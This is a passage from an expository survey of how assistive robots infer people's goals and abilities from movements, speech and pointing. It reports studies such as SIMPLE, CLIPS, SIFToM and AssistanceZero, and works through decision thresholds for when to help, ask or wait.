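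The PHASE dataset contains 500 of these animations, with 100 set aside for testing. Ying and colleagues recruited 200 people, and 20 of them judged each test animation. On average, a participant identified 78% of the agents' goals and 89% of their relations, which could be friendly, neutral or adversarial. SIMPLE's probabilities had a correlation of 0.82 with people's judgments about goals and 0.78 with those about relations. The correlations for all the other models were below 0.6.

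Whether SIMPLE matches human accuracy depends on whether one scores people individually or by majority vote. In the 2021 study, the answer most people gave was right for 97% of the goals, and SIMPLE scored 87%. The new study's 78% is an average over individuals, many of whom make mistakes that a majority vote would cancel out. The new study also offered a longer list of goals. SIMPLE probably does about as well as one attentive person, but less well than a group.

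SIMPLE did worst in scenes where the agents compete, such as by trying to take the same circle to different corners. It identified 59% of the goals in these scenes, against 76% for people, although its margin of error runs from 41% to 77%. In one animation, the green agent steals a circle from the red agent to take it somewhere else, but SIMPLE inferred that the green agent's main goal was to get in the red agent's way. It still recognised 91% of these relations as adversarial. SocialGNN, a neural network trained on PHASE animations, recognised none of them. Two agents in a tug-of-war move together with the object between them, and the network classified this as teamwork.

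The team also built a version of inverse planning without physics. It receives a list of facts at each moment, such as which agent is touching which object, but no forces or masses. In scenes where the agents pursue independent goals, it was good at recognizing that they were acting independently, but it identified only 35% of their goals. However, the list also omits exact positions and speeds, which may explain some of the missing accuracy. A cleaner test would keep the full trajectories and give every agent the same strength.

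SIMPLE also had an advantage that no household robot will have. The team used the same kind of planner and physics engine to make the animations and to interpret them, so the right explanation was always one SIMPLE could find. In a separate test, one group of people watched these animations and another watched versions in which humans controlled the agents. Reassuringly, the two groups gave similar ratings for how likely a human would be to behave that way, but SIMPLE's published scores come from the computer-made animations.

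One of the models that scored below 0.6 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model that Google released in 2025. Ying and colleagues gave it the rules in writing and asked it for the ten most likely goals of each agent. They link its low score to a lack of physical common sense in such models. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the score is little evidence of what vision-language models can do now, and the explanation needs testing again on newer ones.

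A helper also needs to predict what will happen next, if only to stay out of the way. Netanyahu and colleagues tested how well models could use the first five seconds of an animation to predict where everything would be over the next five. SIMPLE's average error was 3.8 units of distance, compared with 7.0 and 7.1 for two neural networks designed to predict pedestrians' paths.

Considering what is physically possible takes a lot of computation. A 20-second animation takes 80 simulated steps, and at each step the planner tries 1,000 short continuations for each agent. With 15 hypotheses and six rounds, the planner tries about 14 million continuations per animation. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that people can hardly be doing this when they understand a scene at a glance, and they plan to train a neural network to give the answers directly.

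### From sliding shapes to a reaching hand

The shapes in PHASE move continuously, as a person's hand does when reaching across a counter, rather than in square-by-square steps like those in the kitchen scene. A designer could divide the space into small cells, but even a cubic metre contains a million cells one centimetre wide, and the robot would still have no record of how fast the hand is moving.

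Inverse motion planning avoids the cells. For each object, a motion planner calculates the shortest path that the hand could take without hitting anything. The robot then checks how much longer the path becomes if the hand starts the way it actually did:

$$P(\text{path so far} \mid g) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\,[\,\text{length so far} + \text{shortest way on to } g - \text{shortest way from the start to } g\,]\big)$$

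Suppose the mug and the plate are each 60 centimetres from the person's hand. The hand moves 20 centimetres and is now 42 centimetres from the mug and 50 from the plate. If the person wants the mug, they have wasted 2 centimetres, and if they want the plate, they have wasted 10. With β = 0.2 per centimetre and equal priors, the probability that they want the mug is 0.83.

If a tall jar stands between the hand's starting point and the plate, the shortest clear path to the plate is 68 centimetres instead of 60. The hand has then gone only 2 centimetres out of its way for either object, so the probability that the person is reaching for the mug returns to 0.5. The jar has the same effect as the wall in the kitchen, and the person's own body can have that effect too. Someone with a stiff shoulder may have to swing the arm out to the side to reach anything in front of them, and a robot that assumes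 a healthy arm will conclude that they are reaching for something at the side.

The agents in SIMPLE are flat shapes, but Ying and colleagues point out that real people have jointed bodies, look at things and make fine movements with their hands. Even in two dimensions, SIMPLE works less well when agents stay in contact. When one agent blocks another, the trajectory no longer shows where the blocked agent was heading, so the best evidence comes from before they touched. A robot watching a carer steady somebody by the arm would face a similar problem.

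### Not interested, or not able?

A person reaches towards a mug on a high shelf, stops, and lowers their arm. They may have decided against the mug, or the shelf may be too high for them to reach. A helpful robot does nothing in the first case and gets the mug down in the second.

The robot can work this out only if it considers ability together with the goal. Suppose it starts with a 0.5 chance that the person wants the mug and an independent 0.8 chance that they can reach the shelf. With invented but plausible likelihoods, the calculation looks like this:

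| Explanation | Before | Chance of reaching up and stopping | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the mug and can reach it | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Wants the mug but can't reach it | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Doesn't want the mug | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The probability that the person wants the mug has risen from 0.5 to about 0.73, so the robot would help. A robot that assumed everybody could reach the shelf would have seen the same arm and started from the same 0.5, but it would have lowered the probability to 0.29 and would not have helped.

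If the robot once saw this person easily take a bowl from the same shelf, it might put the chance that they can reach the shelf at 0.99. The probability that they want the mug then falls to 0.34, and the robot should probably leave them alone.

People who know their limits don't keep testing them. Somebody who has used a wheelchair for ten years will not stretch for a mug on a shelf they have never been able to reach. They will sit below it and do nothing, just as they would if they didn't want the mug, so the robot's estimate of their goal barely changes. The people who most need this kind of help may therefore give a robot the least evidence of what they want.

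### Helpers tested on partners with limits

Two 2024 studies paired simulated helpers with partners of limited ability. In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) described a partner's abilities with six numbers: how high it can reach, how much it can lift, and how well it can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. The helper was not given these numbers or the partner's current goal, so a neural network learned to estimate both from recordings of partners at work.

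The team then trained the helper with rewards. It gained 20 points for completing one of the partner's goals but lost 30 if the partner could have managed alone, so unnecessary help lost it 10 points overall. In one example, a partner carries a potato to the microwave and can't open the door. A helper trained without the penalty opens the door and then switches the microwave off too, while one trained with the penalty opens the door and leaves the rest to the partner.

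Information about ability helped only a little. In an earlier stage of training, before the penalty was added, helpers that received the ability estimates completed 41.9% of tasks, and helpers without them completed 37.4%. If Cao and colleagues ran every combination of room, task and partner they describe, each figure comes from 420 runs, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The helpers without the estimates also needed slightly fewer steps. The full system completed 48.3% of tasks, while a planner that knew the partner's true goal completed 59.3%. The study left out partners who could finish a task unaided, so these results don't show whether the helper would let a fully capable person work alone. The penalty is meant to represent the annoyance of unwanted help, but no real person rated that annoyance.

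*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) made the test harder by giving the helper only the view from its own camera. Its partners included a child who can reach up to 1.5 metres, a wheelchair user whose path a sofa can block, and a frail person with a sixth of normal strength. Each partner tried to bring a set of objects to a certain place, and the helper had to work out which objects and what stood in the partner's way. The table shows the percentage of objects that arrived in four of the eight tasks. The language-model helper combined GPT-4 with a network that recognises actions, and the informed helper knew the goal and could identify every object.

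| Partner and task | Alone | Random helper | Language-model helper | Informed helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 53% | 52% | 65% | 77% |
| Child, destination too high | 28% | 33% | 36% | 61% |
| Wheelchair user, obstacles between rooms | 7% | 21% | 42% | 60% |
| Frail person moving furniture | 17% | 48% | 69% | 76% |

With furniture, even a helper that acted at random almost tripled the result, so much of the benefit comes from having any helper at all. Inference mattered more where the partner wanted only some of the objects, and there the helpers did badly. In the first three tasks, the partner wanted 25% to 47% of the objects the language-model helper delivered, compared with 82% to 90% for the informed helper. The language-model helper's action-recognition network was right 86% of the time on its validation data, but during the task the helper was often too far away or had its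 view blocked.

In the wheelchair task, the sensible first step is to clear the obstacles so that the partner can move. The helpers based on language models often left the obstacles in place and carried objects by themselves. Another helper, which used GPT-4o to interpret the camera images directly, delivered so little in the task with the high destination that the child did slightly better alone. It tended to follow its partner around and sometimes blocked the way. The tests took place in mid-2024, and current models may behave more sensibly.

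Du and colleagues measured how many objects arrived and whether they were the right ones, but not whether the helper had correctly identified what its partner couldn't do. The partners in their tests follow handwritten rules and keep attempting things they can't do, which gives a helper more failures to learn from than an experienced wheelchair user would.

Nobody appears to have run the shelf test with a physical robot and real people, only some of whom can reach the mug. Existing work on robots covers parts of the problem. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a helper learns the limits of a partner's joints, speed and directions of movement by watching it work, and then has to cooperate with it on a new task. But the partner is another robot, and the helper knows the partner's goal in everything it watches, whereas in the shelf test both the goal and the ability are uncertain. *Online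 Learning of Human Constraints from Feedback in Shared Autonomy* (2024) proposes a way for a robot to learn a person's physical limits while they work together, and suggests using it for carrying heavy objects and for rehabilitation.

*PARAssist* (2026) describes a home robot that observes its user through a camera and considers 15 criteria from the standard scales that professionals use to assess whether someone can live and work independently. A professional's existing assessment could be a simpler source of information than the camera. If a therapist has already measured how high someone can reach and how much they can lift, and that person agrees to share the results, the robot can start with a good estimate of their abilities and use their behaviour mainly to infer what they want.

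## How do words and actions together show what a person means?

A request is often the best evidence a robot gets of what a person wants, and people can ask for things they can't reach, such as a mug on a high shelf. But they often leave out details that they expect the listener to work out from what they are doing. They ask for "the key" when there are three, or for "the forks" without saying how many. Noise or slurred speech can hide still more. A robot can fill some of these gaps by combining the words with the person's movements, using the same calculation that it uses for movements alone.

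### A request is another action

People speak for a reason, just as they step left for a reason. Someone who wants the plate is more likely to say "plate" than someone who wants the mug. The robot can therefore estimate how probable an utterance $u$ is under each goal $g$, and multiply that by the probability of the person's movements $a$:

$$P(g \mid a, u) \propto P(u \mid g)\; P(a \mid g)\; P(g)$$

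Suppose the person in the narrow kitchen takes one step left and says a single word while the extractor fan is running. The sound fits "plate" better than "mug", by 0.6 to 0.4, so a robot that relied on the word alone would fetch the plate. With β = 1, the step has a probability of 0.88 if the person wants the mug and 0.12 if they want the plate. If the priors are equal, the mug scores 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.352 and the plate scores 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072, which gives a probability of 0.83 that the person wants the mug.

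If the person had spoken clearly, so that the sound favoured "plate" by 0.99 to 0.01, the probability that they wanted the plate would have been 0.93 despite the step. Designers don't need a separate rule for when words should outweigh movements, because whichever distinguishes the goals more clearly has more influence on the result.

The formula assumes that, for a given goal, what people say doesn't depend on how they move. That is often wrong when people share a job. Someone making breakfast may want both a mug and a plate, walk towards the mug and ask the robot for the plate. If the robot assumes the person wants only one object, it will treat the movement and the request as conflicting evidence and miss that the person is dividing up the work. To understand this, the robot has to consider a plan that includes both the person's actions and its own.

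### One plan for two

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied how an observer could infer a team's goal. In a version of the maze with gems, keys and doors, a human player gives a robot one instruction at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", and then both of them move. Their program treats the human and robot as a single agent with one goal and one plan. This is a simplification, because a single agent would not need to give itself instructions, but it means the program doesn't have to model what the human thinks the robot believes about the human's goal.

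The team compared the program with 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions and half of whom saw only the movements. The program's inferences correlated with people's at 0.96. An instruction made the inference faster and more certain, and the movements then resolved most of the remaining ambiguity.

A helper robot is part of the team, so it has to act on what it infers. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents a program for this called CLIPS, which builds on Sequential Inverse Plan Search. "Pragmatic" here means interpreting what someone says in light of the situation.

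CLIPS models the person as planning for both agents. For every possible goal, it works out how someone who wanted that goal would like the person and the robot to act, and uses the Boltzmann model to give a probability to each pair of actions:

$$\pi(a^h, a^r \mid s) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\, \hat{Q}_g(s, a^h, a^r)\big)$$

Here $a^h$ is the person's action, $a^r$ is the robot's, and $\hat{Q}_g$ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after both. The minus sign makes lower-cost pairs of actions more probable. CLIPS estimates costs only around the current state, so it doesn't have to compute them for every state in advance.

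It then considers what a person with that plan might say. It runs the plan forward several steps and keeps only the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key. A small random selection of these becomes a command $c$, written in a formal notation. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the words the robot heard. Several commands could lie behind the same words, so CLIPS adds them up:

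$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\; P(c \mid \pi)$$

The language model only scores wording, and doesn't choose the goal or the robot's next action. The team used fairly small, older OpenAI models because these models spread their probabilities more widely.

In one of the tests, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot has to work out how many. The table shows how CLIPS would weigh three possible goals, with equal priors and invented likelihoods:

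| The person wants | Likelihood of the third plate | Likelihood of the words | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two places with plates, forks and knives | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Three places with plates, forks and knives | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Three places with plates, bowls and glasses | 0.60 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The words nearly rule out the bowls and glasses but don't indicate how many places the person wants. The third plate settles the number, because someone who wanted two places would have had no reason to put it there.

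### Why the robot's own actions don't count

The joint plan assigns probabilities to both the robot's and the person's actions. An outside observer can use both as evidence, but the robot could make serious mistakes if it treated its own actions as evidence too.

Suppose a person has one of two possible goals. They can reach the first alone, and under the plan for it the robot waits with a probability of 0.9. The second needs the robot's help, and under that plan the robot waits with a probability of 0.1. The robot starts by giving each goal a probability of 0.5, and because it is uncertain, it waits for two steps. If it treats its own waiting as evidence, each step multiplies the odds that no help is needed by 9, and the probability rises to 0.99. The robot will then keep waiting, even though the person has given no sign that they don't need help.

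A robot could also make the opposite mistake by starting towards the plate on a weak guess, then taking its own movement as confirmation that the person wants the plate.

CLIPS avoids this by leaving the probability of the robot's actions out of the update. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write this with computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, which marks something as the result of an intervention. The robot's actions still affect the inference, because the robot interprets the person's next move in the situation those actions helped create. If the robot unlocks a door and the person walks away from it, the person's move is evidence about their goal.

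### Acting before the goal is certain

After each update, CLIPS calculates the expected cost of each action the robot could take. This is the average remaining cost across the possible goals, weighted by each goal's probability. The robot then takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

This can lead to a different choice from acting on the most likely goal. Suppose a person asks the robot to unlock "the red door", but there are two red doors. The robot gives the blue gem a probability of 0.6 and the green gem 0.4. The first door leads only to the blue gem, while the second leads to both by a slightly longer route. With invented costs, the choice looks like this:

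| The robot unlocks | Cost if the goal is the blue gem | Cost if the goal is the green gem | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First door | 8 | 16 | 11.2 |
| Second door | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |

The robot unlocks the second door even though the first would be better for the more likely goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a similar problem, and both CLIPS and people favoured the door that led to both gems.

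CLIPS can also do more than the person asked. In another problem, the player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. A literal assistant fetches only one, but CLIPS fetches both because the plan behind the request includes both and people often mention only part of a plan.

### How much the combination helps

The team tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the gem maze, where the goal was one of four gems. They also tested it on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated home with 6 to 12 possible goals, such as setting a table. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with a literal assistant that looked for an efficient way to do what the person said without considering their goal. In the maze, they also compared it with GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, and 100 people recruited online.

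The table's second column shows the average probability each method gave to the true goal. The third shows what share of the help the method chose was correct. The last shows how many steps the task took compared with CLIPS.

| Method | Probability of the true goal | Correct share of help | Steps compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gem maze** | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 1.26 |
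| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 1.68 |
| Literal assistant | – | 65% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – |
| **VirtualHome** | | | |
| CLIPS | 0.63 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.37 | 59% | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.25 | 61% | 1.30 |
| Literal assistant | – | 64% | 1.48 |

Even a perfect method could not give the true goal a probability of 1 every time, because several goals remained possible in some problems. In the maze, CLIPS chose how to help more accurately than the average person, and its choices had a correlation of 0.96 with people's average ratings.

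The words-only version was nearly as good as CLIPS at choosing help in the maze (90% versus 97%), and with 30 problems that gap could be chance. Unlike the literal assistant, this version still reasons about why someone would say those words. So in the maze, much of the benefit seems to come from connecting the request to a goal, and less from watching the person move. Actions mattered much more in VirtualHome, where an instruction such as the one about forks leaves the number unspecified.

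The team wrote the problems so that words and actions would often be incomplete on their own, which favours a method that uses both. A robot that mostly hears clear, complete requests would benefit less from such a method. However, researchers may have underestimated how often real requests are incomplete. *Situated Instruction Following Under Ambiguous Human Intent* points out that in the usual tests, the robot acts alone in an empty house, which makes the instructions artificially complete.

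GPT-4V's score is out of date, and the model was given only the last frame of each animation. A later benchmark, *VAGUE* (2025), also found that models able to describe a picture were much worse than people at using it to work out what a speaker meant. Newer models may have narrowed that gap too.

CLIPS considers every possible goal, plan and command in turn, which works with a dozen goals but not with the thousands that might arise in a real household. It received the state of the maze or home as symbols, and its partner in the assistance tests was a simulated person who followed the joint plan. CLIPS also cannot ask questions, an option that later systems include in their calculations.

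### Working out the task before the movement

Another way to handle ambiguous requests is to train a neural network to infer what the person means as a separate step. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* that standard methods fail on such requests because they don't treat the person's goal as a hidden part of the situation. Their framework, FISER, first uses the person's earlier actions and the request to infer which part of the job they want help with, then works out what the robot should do.

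Suppose someone has washed the lettuce, taken out a bowl and says, "Pass me that." A network that maps words directly to movements has to learn the right arm movement for every combination of kitchen and request. FISER divides the problem, so the robot would first infer that the person wants help cutting the salad, then look for a knife. If it brings the wrong thing, a designer can check whether it misjudged the person's intention or the kitchen. FISER achieved the best results published at the time on a test of ambiguous household requests. But it learns how behaviour relates to intention from training examples, so it may be less reliable than a planner when a person does something unusual for a good reason.

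### When the robot mishears

FISER and CLIPS receive instructions as text, but a household robot has to interpret speech. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for unclear speech that uses goal inference only when necessary. A speech recogniser transcribes the instruction, and a language model translates the transcript into a task for the robot. If the task is possible and the language model's confidence is high, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the system infers likely goals from the person's actions, works out which parts of the job the person might give to the robot, and checks how well each one fits the transcript.

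In one demonstration, a person put a bowl and milk on the table and asked for the cereal. The speech recogniser transcribed the request as "Can you pass the CD box?", but there was no CD in sight. The bowl and milk suggested that the person wanted cereal, or possibly coffee. "CD box" sounds more like "cereal box" than "coffee", so the robot fetched the cereal.

To test this on a larger scale, the team recorded five people giving 280 instructions for tasks in VirtualHome. They added household and street noise and used software to generate accents and mispronunciations, for a total of 3,080 recordings. SIFToM combined Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, with the language model Llama 3.1.

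| Method | Understood the robot's task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Person's actions only | 44% | 24% |
| Whisper and Llama, speech only | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini Pro, speech only | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini Pro, speech and actions | 70% | 30% |
| SIFToM | 74% | 36% |
| People | 80% | 39% |

A speed-up of 36% means that a job that would take the person 136 steps alone takes 100 with the helper.

Better transcription did not lead to better help. Gemini Pro got 27% of the words wrong from speech alone and Whisper got 39% wrong, yet they identified the task correctly equally often. Many wrong words don't affect the task, but hearing "potato" instead of "tomato" puts the wrong ingredient in the salad.

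SIFToM's mistakes were also less harmful. When it got the task wrong, its choice was still useful to the person 70% of the time, versus less than 40% for the other programs. For example, it might bring the right kind of object in the wrong number. SIFToM's help made the job slower than working alone in 10% of trials, compared with more than 18% for each of the other programs and 4% for people.

The team also filmed 36 videos of a person making breakfast and asking Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to fetch something. SIFToM identified the right task in 83% of them, compared with 64% for Gemini Pro with speech and video. People who watched the videos got all of them right. According to the abstract of a revised version from October 2025, mental inference let a smaller vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, outperform the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and come close to human accuracy. That suggests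 the benefit didn't depend on the older models' weaknesses, though it may shrink again as models improve.

SIFToM's shortcut can fail because the language model's confidence reflects its translation of the transcript, not whether the transcript is correct. If the recogniser writes "potato" when the person said "tomato", and the kitchen contains potatoes, the model's confidence may be high enough for the robot to fetch one without considering the salad. A robot that always combined the two kinds of evidence would avoid this but would need more computation. It is also unclear how well the system would work for someone whose speech has changed after a stroke, since none of the recordings came from people with impaired speech.

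A transcript also leaves out how a person says something. In "Bring the mug and the plate by the sink", a pause after "mug" suggests that only the plate is by the sink. In *Enhancing Speech Instruction Understanding and Disambiguation in Robotics via Speech Prosody*, Sasu, Quartey and colleagues (2025) used prosody (the rhythm, stress and pitch of speech) to work out what the parts of an ambiguous instruction referred to. Their method identified these referents correctly 95.8% of the time on a new dataset of ambiguous speech. A robot could multiply in prosody as one more likelihood.

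### Adding a pointing hand

People often point while they speak, but pointing is less exact than it seems. In *LEGS-POMDP*, He, Tellex and Liu (2026) compared ways to calculate from a camera image where a person is pointing. The best method averaged the lines from the eye, shoulder and elbow to the wrist, and was wrong by 14.4 degrees on average. For an object three metres away, that is an error of about 77 centimetres, enough to confuse a mug with objects beside it.

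Their robot therefore treats pointing as a cone. An object on the central line has the highest likelihood, and the likelihood falls as the angle increases. Speech gives each object a likelihood according to how well it matches the description, and the camera gives one that depends on distance and angle. The robot multiplies the three:

$$P(o \mid s) \propto P_{\text{vision}}^{\,w_v} \times P_{\text{gesture}}^{\,w_g} \times P_{\text{language}}^{\,w_l}$$

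The weights $w$ let designers rely less on an unreliable source. In the kitchen example, if the unclear word had a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, the mug would have a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.83. The robot may infer which object the person wants without having located it, so it then uses a POMDP to plan a search.

He and colleagues tested the system in simulated grids of up to 20 by 20 squares, some of them with deliberately ambiguous objects.

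| What the person gave the robot | Found the right object | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and pointing | 89% | 77 |
| Speech only | 71% | 96 |
| Pointing only | 62% | 123 |
| Nothing | 48% | 162 |
| Wrong pointing | 17% | 91 |
| Wrong speech | 9% | 96 |
| Speech and pointing that conflicted | 2% | 59 |

Speech and pointing work well together because they fail in different ways. In a small test with the robot Spot, three of the five objects were identical red cups. After ten looks at the scene, the robot's uncertainty had fallen by 30% with vision alone, 34% with a spoken description added, 41% with pointing added, and 61% with both. The description alone was little help in choosing between the identical cups.

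The last three rows of the table are more worrying because they show that a robot given a wrong instruction did far worse than one given none. The conflict between speech and pointing should have been a warning, but the robot ended its search sooner than in any other condition and almost always chose the wrong object. When a system multiplies likelihoods, how far it can discount an instruction depends on how likely its designers assumed mistakes to be. If they set that probability too low, one wrong word can outweigh everything the robot sees.

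Counting the same evidence more than once has a similar effect. If the kitchen robot counted the same unclear word ten times, the probability of "plate" would rise from 0.6 to 0.98, even though the person had spoken only once. He and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats speech and pointing as independent, so it ignores the connection between saying "that one" and pointing at it.

### What is left of the difference

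If a robot treats words as evidence of a person's goal, obeying is a special case of inferring. An obedient robot acts as if every goal except the stated one had a likelihood of zero, so nothing the person does can change its interpretation. A robot that infers goals will usually do the same thing when the request is clear and its purpose is ordinary. The two robots behave differently when the words are unclear, incomplete, or in conflict with what the person seems to want.

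The cracked mug is a case of conflict. Suppose there are two mugs, and the person asks for the one with the crack. They may want to drink from it or to keep pencils in it. The numbers are again invented:

| Explanation | Before | Chance of asking for this mug | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to drink and hasn't noticed the crack | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Wants to drink and knows about the crack | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
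| Wants to keep pencils in it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The robot concludes that the request probably defeats its own purpose. It can do so only because it allows for the person having a false belief. CLIPS and SIFToM both assume that the person knows the true state of the world. Under that assumption, someone who wanted a drink would hardly ever ask for the cracked mug, so the probability that the mug is for pencils would rise to 0.67. The robot would then bring the cracked mug, based on a sensible but mistaken explanation of why the person wanted it. To recognise a mistaken request, a robot has to combine pragmatic interpretation with belief inference, which neither CLIPS nor SIFToM does.

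Even a correct inference doesn't settle what the robot should do. If it silently brings the other mug, it will be wrong about one time in four, and the person may not understand why it ignored them. It could instead bring the mug they asked for and mention the crack. If the person then says they still want it, they now know about the crack, so only the table's other two rows apply. The probability that they want the mug for pencils rises to 0.86, and the robot has good reason to do as it was told.

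Some words are mainly instructions to the robot rather than evidence about a goal. A person reaching for a mug on a shelf who says "leave it, I'll manage" may want the mug but also want to get it without help. A robot that considers only which object the person wants could correctly infer the mug and hand it over against their wishes. Designers can add "doing it alone" to the list of goals, but they may also decide that the robot must obey "stop" and "leave it" however confident it is about the goal. They have to choose that rule, because it doesn't follow from the robot's probability estimates.

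## When should a robot help, ask or wait?

A robot that has inferred a goal still has to choose an action. If it estimates a 0.88 probability that the person wants the mug, it could fetch the mug, ask the person, or watch for another step. The best choice depends on how much the right help would benefit the person, how much trouble the wrong help would cause, and how much a question would bother them.

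### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that bringing the right object saves the person in the narrow kitchen four steps. Bringing the wrong one costs them six, because they have to put it somewhere and walk around the robot. A question costs the equivalent of one step, and the answer settles which object the person wants. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier object, helping without asking is worth, on average,

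$$4p - 6(1-p) = 10p - 6$$

steps. Asking is worth 4 − 1 = 3 whatever $p$ is, because the robot then always brings the right object. Helping without asking is therefore better only when $p$ is above 0.9. After the person's first step left, with β = 1, $p$ is 0.88 and helping is worth 2.8, so the robot should ask. After the second step, $p$ is 0.98 and helping is worth 3.8, so the robot should simply fetch the mug.

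If the robot can't ask because the person is on the phone, it has to choose between helping and doing nothing, which is worth 0. It should help whenever $p$ is above 0.6.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If the right help saves $G$, the wrong help costs $L$, and a question costs $c$ (less than $G$), the robot should help without asking when

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{G+L}$$

For someone who finds it hard to speak, a question might count as three steps, which lowers the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. The threshold rises when a mistake can't be undone. If the robot is about to throw away paper that may be an unread letter, and a mistake would count as 96 steps, the threshold is 0.99. A robot that used the same threshold for every task and person would ask some people too often and take too many risks with others.

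Waiting can also be worthwhile. After the first step left, the person has a 79% chance of stepping left again, which would raise $p$ to 0.98. Otherwise they will step back, which would return $p$ to 0.5, and the robot would have to ask. If waiting doesn't delay the help, perhaps because the robot is still putting down a pan, it is worth about 3.65 steps, more than asking at once. But if waiting delays the help by one step and the help then saves one step less, waiting is worth only about 2.66 steps, and the robot should ask now.

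Designers need a basis for choosing these penalties. Smart Help scored needed help at 20 points and unneeded help at −10, so helping raised the expected score whenever the chance that the partner needed it was above one in three. Using these scores means assuming that people will tolerate up to two unwanted interventions for each useful one. *GOMA* (2024) describes an experiment in which 12 participants exchanged messages with an assistant in a simulated home and rated whether it was helpful and whether it communicated more than necessary.

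### A reward that only the person knows

Instead of writing separate rules for helping, asking and waiting, designers can derive all three from one objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same score. The score is the human's reward, which depends on something only the human knows, written θ. In the kitchen, θ is whether the person wants the mug or the plate. The robot starts with a prior over θ, and both players try to maximise

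$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $R$ is the reward. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything uncertain, including θ. Researchers now often call this an *assistance game*.

The shared score avoids a problem with inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that this person's reward function favours having coffee. If the robot adopted that function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot always aims to increase the person's reward, so it uses what it has learned to bring them coffee.

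A robot that infers a person's goal first and helps afterwards watches the person act as if the robot weren't there. In an assistance game, the robot learns about the goal while it helps. It has a reason to ask a question or try something out, even without an extra reward for learning, because better information will improve its later help. The person also has a reason to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that a person can do better by giving a robot a slightly worse demonstration. A woman can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot sees what she makes and can then produce 90 of one item or 50 of each. A staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. On her own, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes she is acting as if alone would conclude from this that she prefers staples, without knowing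 how slightly, and would produce 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot produces 50 of each, worth 50.

A robot that expects people to move efficiently can misread someone who is trying to help it. For example, a person who knows the robot is watching might swing an arm out towards a mug before walking to it, to show the robot their goal. The robot would see the gesture as wasted effort.

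Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a single POMDP. The robot only has to remember the current state and its posterior over θ, which is what inverse planning calculates. However, the proof assumes that the human and the robot can agree on their strategies in advance, which they acknowledge is infeasible in reality. In their experiment, a program played the human, and the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones across 500 randomly chosen reward functions.

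### Building a house without seeing the plan

Before *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* uses the video game Minecraft, where a player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see or ask about. The building space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The player and the assistant share a score that rises by 1 for every correct change to a block and falls by 1 for every wrong one. If the assistant thinks a block belongs in a certain place with probability $p$, putting it there changes the score by $2p - 1$ on average, so, considering that block alone, the assistant should place it when $p$ is above 0.5.

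A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues reasoned that it was trying to use very noisy scores to learn what the player wanted and, at the same time, what to do about it.

Their program, AssistanceZero, separates the two. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate which type of block belongs in each place. It also predicts the player's next action, suggests actions for the assistant, and estimates the future score. A search procedure then uses these predictions to try out many possible sequences of moves by the player and the assistant before the assistant acts. The method extends AlphaZero, a program for board games such as chess and Go, to a game in which the assistant doesn't know the objective.

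The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried models that choose nearly optimal actions, including one that approximates the Boltzmann model. These models predicted real players' actions very poorly and produced the worst assistants. They completed at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players completed 42%. Networks that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning produced a simulated player that behaved like a person and completed 44% of a house in the same time. These results are a reason for caution about inverse planning, because many of its models assume that people are only slightly worse than optimal.

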